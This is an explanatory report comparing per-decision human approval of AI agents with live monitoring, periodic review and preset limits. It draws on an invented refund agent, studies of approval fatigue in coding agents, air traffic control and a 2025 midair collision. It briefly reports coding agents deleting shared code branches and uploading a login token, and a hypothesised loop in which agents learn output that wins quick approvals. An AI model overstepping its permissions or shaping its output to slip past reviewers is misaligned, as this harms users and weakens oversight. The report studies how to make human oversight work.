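# Overseeing deployed AI systems by monitoring instead of approving each decision

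## What is the difference between approving each decision and overseeing a system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and correct it when it goes wrong. It has two basic forms. In the first, which engineers and lawyers usually call having a "human in the loop", a person approves each decision before it takes effect. In the second, called having a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches how it performs and steps in when there is trouble. The loop is the cycle in which a machine takes in information, decides, acts, and takes in the result.

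"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" differ by one preposition, and people often confuse them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that some computer scientists use "human in the loop" for an annotator who labels the training examples that a learning system predicts with the least confidence. Others use it for a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The learning system has to wait for the annotator, but the hiring software can proceed without the manager, who may not have opened it for months. A company that buys an AI product "with a human in the loop" could be getting either arrangement.

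### One refund agent, four arrangements

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as write text, to handle refunds. The agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order, and either pays or refuses. In this invented example, it makes 2,000 decisions a day, spread evenly around the clock at about 83 an hour, and pays out $40,000 on a normal day. At 10 a.m. one Tuesday, the agent starts to misread a new line in the returns policy and begins refunding customers for goods they have kept.

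If a clerk has to approve every refund, the agent only makes recommendations, and no money moves until the clerk approves. Good and bad refunds arrive in the same queue, so the clerk can stop all the bad ones after noticing the pattern, but will let them all through by approving without checking. When the clerk is out sick, even customers who deserve refunds don't get them.

Under monitoring, the same person has a live screen and a stop button, and the agent pays without waiting for approval. The supervisor sees the hourly total climbing, opens a few cases, and presses stop at 10:40. By then the agent has made about 55 decisions since the trouble started, and the shop has already paid for the mistakes among them. If the supervisor had been at lunch, the agent would have kept going.

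A shop that relies on a weekly audit doesn't find the problem until the following Monday, when its auditor checks a sample of cases, notices the pattern and rewrites the agent's instructions. This corrects the coming week's refunds, but the agent has already made about 12,000 decisions. For the mistaken refunds among them, the shop can only write to the customers and ask for its money back.

The shop might instead have no one watching on Tuesday and rely on limits a manager set before launch of $100 per refund and $60,000 in total refunds per day. The agent keeps making its mistake within those limits. The shop knows the most it can lose in a day, but no one has found the error, so it could continue for months.

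### A gate or a switch

No refund goes out until the approving clerk acts, but refunds go out even if the live supervisor, the auditor or the manager does nothing. Baum and Laux base their classification on this difference.

Baum and Laux define a person as being in the loop of a decision process if and only if no run of the process can effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. The missing contribution must be the reason no decision is produced, which excludes coincidences. A person is on the loop if every default run produces a decision, but in some possible run the person steps in and prevents, changes or overrides the decision or the process itself. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They call the first person's contribution "constitutive"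 and the second's "corrective".

The word "effectively" in the definition settles how to classify a system whose human sign-off has become a formality, as it has at many companies. For example, an agent may fill in refund forms and a clerk may initial three hundred of them in a morning. If the payment software won't release a refund without those initials, the clerk is still a gate and the system doesn't decide by itself.

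Having a person approve each decision does not guarantee oversight, because that person may sign off without reading. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who has systematic preparation for the job and a real chance to monitor, intervene and so substantially reduce the risks. They argue that European law requires roughly the same.

At the other extreme, a supervisor watches the live screen all day and never presses stop. Every refund that day would have gone out even if nobody had been watching, so the watching made no causal difference to any of them. But the supervisor would have stopped a bad refund if one had come up, and Baum and Laux think much of good oversight consists in this readiness.

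When the supervisor stops a refund, he or she is as necessary to that outcome as a clerk who must approve it. The two roles differ across the full range of decisions the process might produce, because the clerk is necessary for every decision and the supervisor only for the ones he or she changes.

The labels apply to individual processes, and most systems contain several. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Similarly, if the refund agent paid claims of up to $100 by itself and passed larger ones to a clerk, only the larger claims would have a human in the loop.

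### Stepping in before, during or after

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of on-the-loop oversight by when a person can act. In the synchronous mode, a person monitors in real time and can intervene immediately, like the supervisor with the stop button. Only this supervisor can still change a refund that is going wrong. In the asynchronous mode, a person checks logs or samples at intervals, as the weekly auditor does, and corrects what the system will do next by adjusting its settings or having the provider retrain it. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets the bounds before the system runs, as the manager did with the $100 and $60,000 limits.

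Baum and Laux see a deeper gap between the anticipatory mode and the other two. A supervisor or an auditor asks whether a decision was acceptable, while someone who sets limits in advance asks whether the range of decisions open to the system is narrow enough. People might settle for this when they can't intervene in time. A self-driving car, for example, brakes in an emergency too fast for a person to correct it, but a person can adjust the sensitivity of the braking beforehand. Baum and Laux suggest that setting limits may remain workable for AI agents that act too quickly, or on too large a scale, for anyone to follow, though they leave the fuller argument to later work.

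A limit counts as anticipatory oversight if it applies to a system already in service, fits a particular setting, and can still be revised in light of how the system behaves. Without these conditions, the programmer who wrote the refund software would be overseeing it forever, since every design choice restricts what a system will later do. The distinction between oversight and design depends on who can revise what. Baum and Laux borrow two roles from the EU's AI Act: the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer (here, the shop), which uses it under its own authority. A cap that the provider built in and nobody can revise is just design. Similarly, a manager who set the limit at $60,000 in January and never looked at it again has a weak claim to be overseeing the system.

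The modes are harder to apply to work that goes out in batches. Suppose the agent makes refund decisions all day, but the shop pays them together at six in the evening, after someone has looked through the list. Baum and Laux class decisions "released only after batch review" as synchronous with a delay, because a person can intervene before they take effect, however long the delay is. As in the weekly audit, a person checks finished decisions at a fixed time, but this isn't periodic review because the reviewer can still stop any refund before it is paid, which the Monday auditor can't do.

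That fits only some batches. If the payments go out at six unless somebody holds them, the reviewer is a switch with a long time to act. If they go out only when the reviewer presses "release", the reviewer is a gate under Baum and Laux's own rule about sign-offs. It may be a poor gate, because a reviewer who opens twenty of 2,000 refunds and releases them all has approved 1,980 based only on those twenty.

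### The break in the levels of automation

Automation researchers have long ranked machines on a ten-level scale. At the bottom a person does everything, and at the top the computer decides and acts without regard to anyone. Baum and Laux quote levels 5 and 6 from the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

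On the scale, moving from level 5 to level 6 is one more small step towards automation. The refund clerk's screen might hardly change. At level 5 it shows a $42 refund and a button marked "approve", and at level 6 it shows the same refund with a button marked "reject" and a sixty-second countdown. But if the clerk takes an hour for lunch, about 83 customers wait at level 5, while at level 6 the agent settles about 83 claims that no person has seen. Baum and Laux draw the line between gate and switch between these two levels, and they object that a scale of degrees hides a change of kind. They would still keep the scale because it grades how much authority a machine has, and they offer their own distinction as a complement.

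The difference can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose one shop's clerk must approve each payment and always does, while another shop's clerk can reject payments but never does. Both shops pay the same people the same sums. The difference appears when a clerk is absent or starts to have doubts, because payments at the first shop wait for approval, while those at the second go out unless the clerk rejects them.

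### From undersea robots to weapons to AI

The ten levels come from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people and computers might share the work of operating undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely. Nobody could then build a robot to do such jobs unaided, and steering every movement by hand through murky water over a slow link was clumsy. The compromise was supervisory control, in which the machine decides for itself over short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or takes over directly. Within a few years this was a recognised type of job on land too, and the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs whose holders had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

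Military planners applied the idea to drones and used "man on the loop" as another name for supervisory control. The US Air Force expected people to move increasingly from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. Campaigners against autonomous weapons then defined the terms. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input. Official terms differed, and Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its "human-in-the-loop weapon" with the "semi-autonomous weapon system" in the Defense Department's directive.

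The labels can be hard to apply to weapons too. C-RAM is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. According to a US Army publication cited by Human Rights Watch, a human operator certified each target. Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch also quote, described the operator as having only a veto, with half a second to use it. The first account sounds like approving each decision, and the second like overseeing a system. The operator of a German system, the NBS Mantis, "only has to monitor" it, and the sources don't make clear whether monitoring included any power to override. If it didn't, the operator was not on the loop by Baum and Laux's definition. Human Rights Watch classed on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous where supervision was so limited that the person might as well have been absent.

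Baum and Laux acknowledge this military history and intend their definitions to make the military usage more precise and more general. The words therefore have two senses in AI policy, one from weapons and one from machine learning (the annotator), and the two don't match.

### Control, oversight and the people who do them

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw the main distinction differently, using "supervision" for the whole subject and dividing it into control and oversight. Control is operational and consists of technical or management measures, taken before or during operation, that prevent failures. Oversight either happens after the fact or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them, and give people reasons to avoid the next one. They base this partly on research about company boards, where control means the capacity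 to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself.

The approving clerk and the manager's spending limits both count as control, since both can keep a bad refund from going out. The Monday audit is oversight. The live supervisor is harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood include real-time monitoring in what they call "active oversight", but they grant that oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control. The supervisor is therefore overseeing until they press stop and controlling after that, which makes the distinction hard to use for the arrangement most people mean by "on the loop".

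Manheim and Homewood's factory example shows another weakness, which the causal scheme shares, because the classification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In the example, an automated production line ends at an inspector who rejects faulty goods. If the system includes only the machinery, the inspector oversees its output from outside, but if it also includes the inspector, the same factory has a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood treat the choice of boundary as a management decision that affects how people then run the line. Similarly, a clerk who stands between the refund agent's verdict and the payment is a gate only if "deciding a refund" ends with the payment rather than with the verdict.

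This scheme is useful because it distinguishes measures that prevent harm from those that only detect it. Detection is sometimes enough, as when a bank catches a fraud after the payment and can still reverse it. Manheim and Homewood propose that developers and deployers write down, for each method of supervision, which risks it addresses, when it takes effect, what the person does, what conditions it depends on and how it can fail. They also warn that some systems may have no adequate form of supervision.

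Neither scheme has much to offer a manager who needs to know whom to hire. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, come closer. They separate the task that the AI system performs from the oversight of it, and then split the oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer someone halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. The systemic layer works on many cases together: a designer notices that a model's accuracy is drifting, and retrains it. In the compliance layer someone enforces legal and contractual duties. Their example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order that a model be retrained. (They define this layer, too, as monitoring in real time, which sits oddly with the example.)

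The layers are roles, and one person can fill several. For example, a radiologist who overrides a report may also tell the developers that the same mistake keeps recurring. But each role must be explicitly assigned to someone, because Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as deliberate. When they applied their template to a hiring system, they found two officially designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the job to the other, which looking only at gates and switches would not have revealed.

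Applied to the refund agent, the schemes sort the four arrangements roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | Baum and Laux | Manheim and Homewood | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves every refund | No refund goes out | In the loop | Control | Real-time layer, or part of the task itself |
| Supervisor watches live with a stop button | Refunds go out | On the loop, synchronous | Active oversight, turning into control when the supervisor presses stop | Real-time layer |
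| Auditor reviews a sample each week | Refunds go out | On the loop, asynchronous | Oversight | Systemic layer, or compliance if the auditor checks legal duties |
| Manager fixes spending limits beforehand | Refunds go out, up to the limit | On the loop, anticipatory | Control | Systemic layer, when someone revises the limits |

The causal line is the most useful way to separate approving from watching because anyone can test it by sending the person home and seeing whether the refunds still go out. From here on, *per-decision review* means that no decision takes effect until a person has approved or completed it. *On-the-loop oversight* means that the system acts by default and a person can prevent, change or correct what it does. It covers *continuous monitoring*, where the supervisor watches the system as it runs and can intervene at once, and *periodic review*, where someone examines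 records or samples after the decisions have taken effect. "Oversight" therefore includes live watching, unlike in Manheim and Homewood's usage. Baum and Laux also count *limits set in advance* as a way of being on the loop, but this report names them separately because a $60,000 ceiling holds whether or not anybody is watching.

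## What does approving every decision achieve, and where does it break down?

A clerk who approves every refund can examine each act and stop it before it happens, even if nobody could have noticed or undone it later. A live supervisor, an auditor and a spending cap can't do this. Suppose the refund agent is about to email a customer's home address to a stranger who claims to be her. The weekly auditor may find that email but can't unsend it. Or suppose the agent wrongly refuses an honest claim and the customer gives up without complaining. The totals on the supervisor's screen barely change, and the shop never finds out. A clerk who read both cases properly would catch both mistakes. A spending cap, like any limit set in advance, also stops acts before they happen, but only the kinds that somebody foresaw.

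Coding agents, programs that write software and run commands on a developer's computer, have made mistakes of this kind. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes some from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code store. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked the user before it changed a file or ran most commands. This gave the user a chance to stop a mistake before the agent acted, but only if they understood the command and kept reading the prompts.

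### A hundred hours a day

If a clerk needs three minutes to check a refund, checking 2,000 refunds a day takes 100 hours. That requires thirteen people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Because the agent works around the clock, even four clerks on duty day and night would fall slightly behind. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, the shop spends $2,500 a day checking $40,000 of refunds.

A shop that balks at this might give the whole queue to one clerk, who then has about 14 seconds per case, enough to read the amount and the agent's one-line reason and press "approve". If 40 of the day's 2,000 decisions are wrong, a clerk who approves everything unread still gets 98% of them right and keeps no customer waiting. Thinking about each case puts the clerk behind, and the agent usually turns out to be right. So the clerk stops reading but keeps approving. Software developers call this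 approval fatigue, and it results in rubber-stamping, which means approving decisions without judging them.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on software practitioners who use coding agents, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the pressure to deliver, so a manager can't take it as a sign of trust. Refusing requests can also cause problems. One practitioner turned down several, watched the agent try another approach, and could no longer tell whether it was staying within the boundary.

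*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage by agents to users' files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, nicknamed "YOLO mode", because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so some users approved harmful commands without useful information about what they would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Because the sample includes only reports of damage, it can't show how often prompts prevented it.

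### What reviewers miss when they look

Fatigue explains the clerk who doesn't look. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also affects clerks who do.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment from October, 36 people each did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly wrong, and sometimes defective in a way that didn't show. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, confidence, physiological signals and results. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran generic checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the problem, while others had that evidence but misread it.

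The sample is small and the tasks are all programming, but the result suggests that paying more attention is a weak remedy. A refund clerk could confirm that the order exists and the amount matches, and still approve a refund based on a misreading of the returns policy.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes the largest of the recent experiments, for which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command, and the rest approved it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5%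 among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

These results call for caution because the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. Each met only one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic was also promoting an alternative, since the same post announced that an automated check would replace most prompts by default. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11% that the automated check let through.

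Even with those reservations, 13.6% is very low for a danger meant to be obvious. If refund clerks did no better, they would catch about five of the day's 40 wrong decisions. Refund clerks may not behave like coding testers, but a shop should have a reason for assuming they do much better.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (February 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. The agent normally showed users a long list of its steps with summaries in between. Participants who worked from that list missed small errors that had large effects.

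In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. This was true of decision tasks and of tasks where the AI alone did better than the person. Those experiments predate today's coding agents, and a poor average can come from rejecting good advice as well as from accepting bad advice. The three 2026 experiments test more directly whether people notice when an agent's work is wrong, and in all of them people often didn't.

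### From gate to switch in Claude Code

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted roughly 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts in real work, and that people pay less attention to each prompt the more of them they see. By August Anthropic's figure was 97%.

An approval rate that high doesn't by itself prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The figure looks bad because of the planted commands. Anthropic also compares it with the whole plans Claude presents for approval, which users reject 39% of the time. That may well mean they read plans more closely, though users can also reject a safe plan because they wanted something else.

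Many users have turned off some or all approval prompts themselves. In the same August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

This grows with experience, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) showed in February. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. New users broke in on 5% of the agent's turns, and experienced users on about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.)

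People who trust the agent with more also interrupt it more, because once they turn off the approval prompts, they can object only by pressing the stop button. Users who approve each action can object at the prompt and seldom need to interrupt. If experienced users had stopped caring, interruptions should have fallen along with approvals. Anthropic therefore interprets the pattern as a change of strategy, from approving actions to watching and stepping in.

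That is a reasonable account of how people work, but it isn't evidence that they work safely. An interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught an error. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone. The rise from 5% to 9% of turns might consist largely of objections that the same people would previously have made when asked for approval. Nobody knows how many of the other 91% of turns users should have stopped.

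The comparison between new and experienced users also has problems. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February was averaging about five a day. These people may have differed from casual users from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approval. It also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, because developers can test and compare code before releasing it. By contrast, checking a legal opinion can take as much expertise as writing one.

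Anthropic uses these findings to advise policymakers against requiring people to approve every action, arguing that such a rule would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The usage figures support the claim about friction, but they don't measure harm, so they can't show whether the rule would improve safety.

The August post comes closer. Among sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and a model did the grading. The post also compares a person with software, so it doesn't show whether a person with a stop button catches more than the same person approving each action.

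### What developers do instead

In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described how they oversaw coding agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at one large technology company.

The developers rarely watched an agent at work. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and those who did mostly skimmed. Often an indirect sign alerted them, such as a run that had gone on too long, which fits with users making 17% of their interruptions because the agent was slow or excessive. This is less reassuring than active monitoring. The developers may have watched so little because they broke their work into small tasks, which the agent finished before watching seemed worthwhile. They might behave differently with agents that run for hours.

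These developers put in most of their effort before and after the run. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. Afterwards, they reviewed the code. Where code can't join the product until a developer accepts it, this review is also an approval step, so some of these developers had moved their approval from individual commands to the finished work. Approving the finished work protects the product from bad code, but it doesn't stop the agent from running a command that wipes a database during the run.

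Developers also took shortcuts at the later gate. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and deferred to the agent on unfamiliar ground, where they were least able to check it. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read, not laziness. The Go developer, however, did read every line and still showed automation bias.

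*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the more pessimistic argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than its user can follow, so the user goes from doing the work to approving it. Someone who no longer does the work loses the skill to judge it, and is then least prepared for the rare case that needs a person. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat a tired user's quick approval as a sign of success and train the next system on it, that system may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed output that attracts more quick approvals.

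The evidence for these steps is uneven. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with the claim about fatigue, but the experiment covered a single session, so it can't show whether skills decline over months. For that claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into earlier automation, users' own reports, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, which is a different task from overseeing an agent. They also cite the developer interview study, which shares an author with their paper, so the two aren't fully independent. They present the training loop as a hypothesis.

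Even if the whole argument is right, it doesn't favour monitoring over approval. A supervisor with a stop button gets no more practice at deciding refunds than a clerk who clicks "approve", and people's attention also lapses when they monitor something for a long time.

### Can better approvals repair the gate?

Defenders of approval can reply that this shows only what happens when people face too many bad prompts. Several fixes are available, and each solves part of the problem.

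The obvious fix is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic reports that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a walled-off area in which it can work freely, cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter that blocks dangerous actions, lets low-risk ones through, and sends a person only the rest, sorted by whether the action can be undone and how much damage it could do. Suppose the refund shop sends its clerk only claims above $100, and there are 100 of those a day. The clerk can again spend three minutes on each, for a total of five hours.

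But the shop has stopped approving the other 1,900 decisions. Approval works better because it covers fewer decisions, and the rest need some other kind of oversight. Someone also has to sort the cases correctly, and an email about a $15 refund might still give away a customer's address. Approving only irreversible actions could still require many approvals. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, but its example was sending an email to a customer, which a refund agent may do 2,000 times a day.

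Asking for approval less often doesn't seem to be enough either. Anthropic's testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before fatigue had much time to build up.

Batching addresses a different weakness. Someone who approves steps one at a time can permit each of them and miss what they add up to, the problem described in the title of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). A clerk who sees three $90 refunds separately might approve them all without noticing that they go to the same customer for the same lamp. Seeing them together would help. Anthropic's Plan Mode similarly shows the user the agent's whole plan before it acts, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with it. The shortcut that the interviewed developers took is dangerous because approving a plan constrains the agent only if the agent follows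 it.

Better displays have a mixed record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* introduced a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but it made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. They also felt more confident, which is arguably a step backwards for reviewers whose accuracy hasn't improved.

The most demanding fix is to have the clerk decide first. People are more likely to agree with a system's verdict if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring, so Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their decision before the agent's appears. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, that a person who can only say "proceed" or "halt" is especially prone to automation bias and fatigue. They prefer systems where the person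 contributes something the machine needs. For example, a driver who chooses among several routes has more to do than one who accepts or rejects a single route. They base their argument on formal analysis and earlier literature, with no new experiment.

Having the clerk decide before seeing the agent's decision should weaken anchoring, but then the agent saves no labour. With 2,000 refunds, the shop is back to 100 hours of work a day. The shop could still use this method for a few large or unusual claims. Users may also dislike it, since Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that people prefer systems that let them rely on the machine too much.

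So the repairs make approval more credible for a small number of decisions but help little when people must approve everything. Even while turning most approval prompts off, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. None of the experiments above tested approval where it ought to work best, with an expert who has time to study a rare, clearly marked high-stakes decision.

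A shop can test whether its approval step works. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control without the substance, and recommends testing whether reviewers have the time, evidence and authority to disagree. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests capping the number of reviews per person, tracking how long each takes, and adding known errors to the queue to see who catches them. The refund shop could add twenty fake bad claims to a day's queue, with payment disabled. If the clerk stops only three, the manager learns that the clerk missed most of them, which a year of signed approvals would not show. Mitchell and colleagues also favour planted errors, but warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that clerks who know what the manager is measuring may become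 good at spotting the plants.

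## What does an air traffic controller supervise, and how far does the comparison hold?

If no clerk can properly read 2,000 refunds a day, the shop might have one person watch the refund agent on a live screen instead. Air traffic control seems to show that this can work. A controller watches all the traffic in one part of the sky, perhaps a dozen aircraft, without flying any of them. The controller steps in when two aircraft get too close.

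The comparison holds only in part. Controllers approve much of what aircraft do before it happens, and the pilots are also trying to avoid a crash. When controllers only watch, they tend to notice problems later than when they are directing traffic.

### How controllers work

Controllers divide airspace into sectors, each with its own controller or small team. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used a simplified version of the job. An aircraft approaching the sector flashes until the participant accepts it, and flashes again on its way out until the participant hands it over. In between, the participant looks for conflicts. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will come within five nautical miles horizontally while less than 1,000 feet apart vertically.

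This separation rule lets a controller measure danger well before anyone gets hurt. Two aircraft that break it may still be four miles apart, and the radar picture refreshes every few seconds.

An airliner normally needs the controller's permission, called a clearance, to take off, land, or change its route or height. If the controller suddenly stopped talking, aircraft waiting to take off would stay on the ground, so for takeoffs the controller is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The controller is a switch for aircraft already in the air, because they would keep flying as last cleared, with their pilots steering, and two on crossing paths would keep getting closer.

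An aircraft can't stop in midair, so the controller has to find it another safe path. The refund supervisor can halt all payments, which makes the refund agent easier to supervise than an airliner in this respect.

Supervisors and traffic managers limit how much one controller has to watch. According to Gaube and colleagues, supervisors monitor the load in each sector and can split a busy sector or merge quiet ones. Traffic managers can delay flights on the ground or ask for more space between arrivals.

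Software also monitors the traffic, and a conflict alert sounds in the control room when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Airliners carry a separate device, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of the controller. It first alerts the pilots to nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, gives them an instruction for avoiding it. The pilots must follow that instruction immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's, according to US guidance summarised by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), which investigates the country's air accidents.

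### When controllers only watch

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would have watched traffic instead of directing it, like a refund clerk who can stop refunds but no longer approves each one.

Metzger and Parasuraman tested this change with simulated traffic in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (2001). In active control, controllers looked for conflicts and gave instructions to resolve them. In passive monitoring, the same controllers only clicked a button when they saw a conflict. The detailed results below come from an unsigned online summary, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*. It lists 14 participants, while the paper's abstract lists 18, so its other figures may be unreliable.

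The controllers missed about 15% of potential conflicts in moderate traffic, which averaged 11 aircraft, and about 65% in heavy traffic, which averaged 17. The number they missed did not differ significantly between controlling and monitoring. But they reported the conflicts they noticed an average of 251 seconds ahead when controlling and 197 seconds ahead when monitoring. This difference came entirely from heavy traffic, where monitoring made them almost two minutes slower.

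So the misses depended mainly on the amount of traffic, which supports limiting a supervisor's load at least as much as it supports keeping approvals. The controllers' mental workload was about the same whether they were monitoring or actively controlling traffic, perhaps because active controllers also had to resolve conflicts but found watching the traffic easier.

The controllers had little experience of free flight, and practice might have narrowed the gap. They were also monitoring pilots rather than software. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) had suggested that losing authority to pilots might affect a controller in much the same way as losing it to automation. This is plausible, but Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment didn't test it.

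*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites two other studies with similar results. Endsley and Rodgers found that controllers were poor at detecting conflicts when they passively watched recorded traffic. Willems and Truitt found that controllers who only monitored were slower to answer questions about the traffic, and remembered less of it as the load increased.

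The experiment by Griffiths and colleagues comes closer to AI, because its participants, 204 students, supervised software. Half had automation that resolved conflicts by itself. The other half had automation that only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students decided whether to act. In both groups, the automation failed on six of 30 conflicts. The students with less to do, whose automation resolved conflicts, took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the ones it missed, but they didn't miss significantly more of them. The 2001 experiment found the same pattern.

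The participants were students, not controllers, and they met a failure in one in five conflicts. Rarer failures are harder to catch, and if the refund agent gets 40 of its 2,000 daily decisions wrong, its supervisor will meet a failure in only one in 50 cases.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional airliner that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reconstructs the accident almost second by second. It is an unusually detailed account of a supervisor who had the power to intervene but ran out of time.

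One controller was handling takeoffs and landings that night while also keeping helicopters out of the planes' way. The tower had combined the two positions, as its procedures allowed. Five fully qualified controllers were on duty, but three of them were on a break. KTVZ, a local broadcaster, reports that the NTSB considered the tower adequately staffed, but the tower hadn't put a second controller on the busiest job.

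The controller had eight aircraft on his frequency seven minutes before the collision, ten about three and a half minutes before it, and twelve, including five helicopters, with 90 seconds to go. In the last three minutes he made 7.7 radio transmissions a minute, up from about 4.5 earlier. He told investigators that he had begun to feel "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident, but that he believed his workload was decreasing around the time it happened, even though the number of aircraft had been rising. A manager who relies on supervisors to say when they have too much to watch may hear about it too late.

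#### From approval to monitoring

Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner. It was then about 6.5 nautical miles south of them, and its lights were among those of several other planes. The helicopter's instructor pilot replied that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of another aircraft by watching it. The controller agreed.

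With that approval, the controller went from approving the helicopter's path to monitoring it, and the helicopter would continue down the river unless he stepped in. He also couldn't check what he had approved, because he didn't know which lights the crew were looking at. The NTSB concluded that the instructor pilot had reported the traffic in sight without positively identifying the airliner. Because of poor radio reception, the crew hadn't heard that the airliner was circling to a different runway, so they didn't expect it to cross their path.

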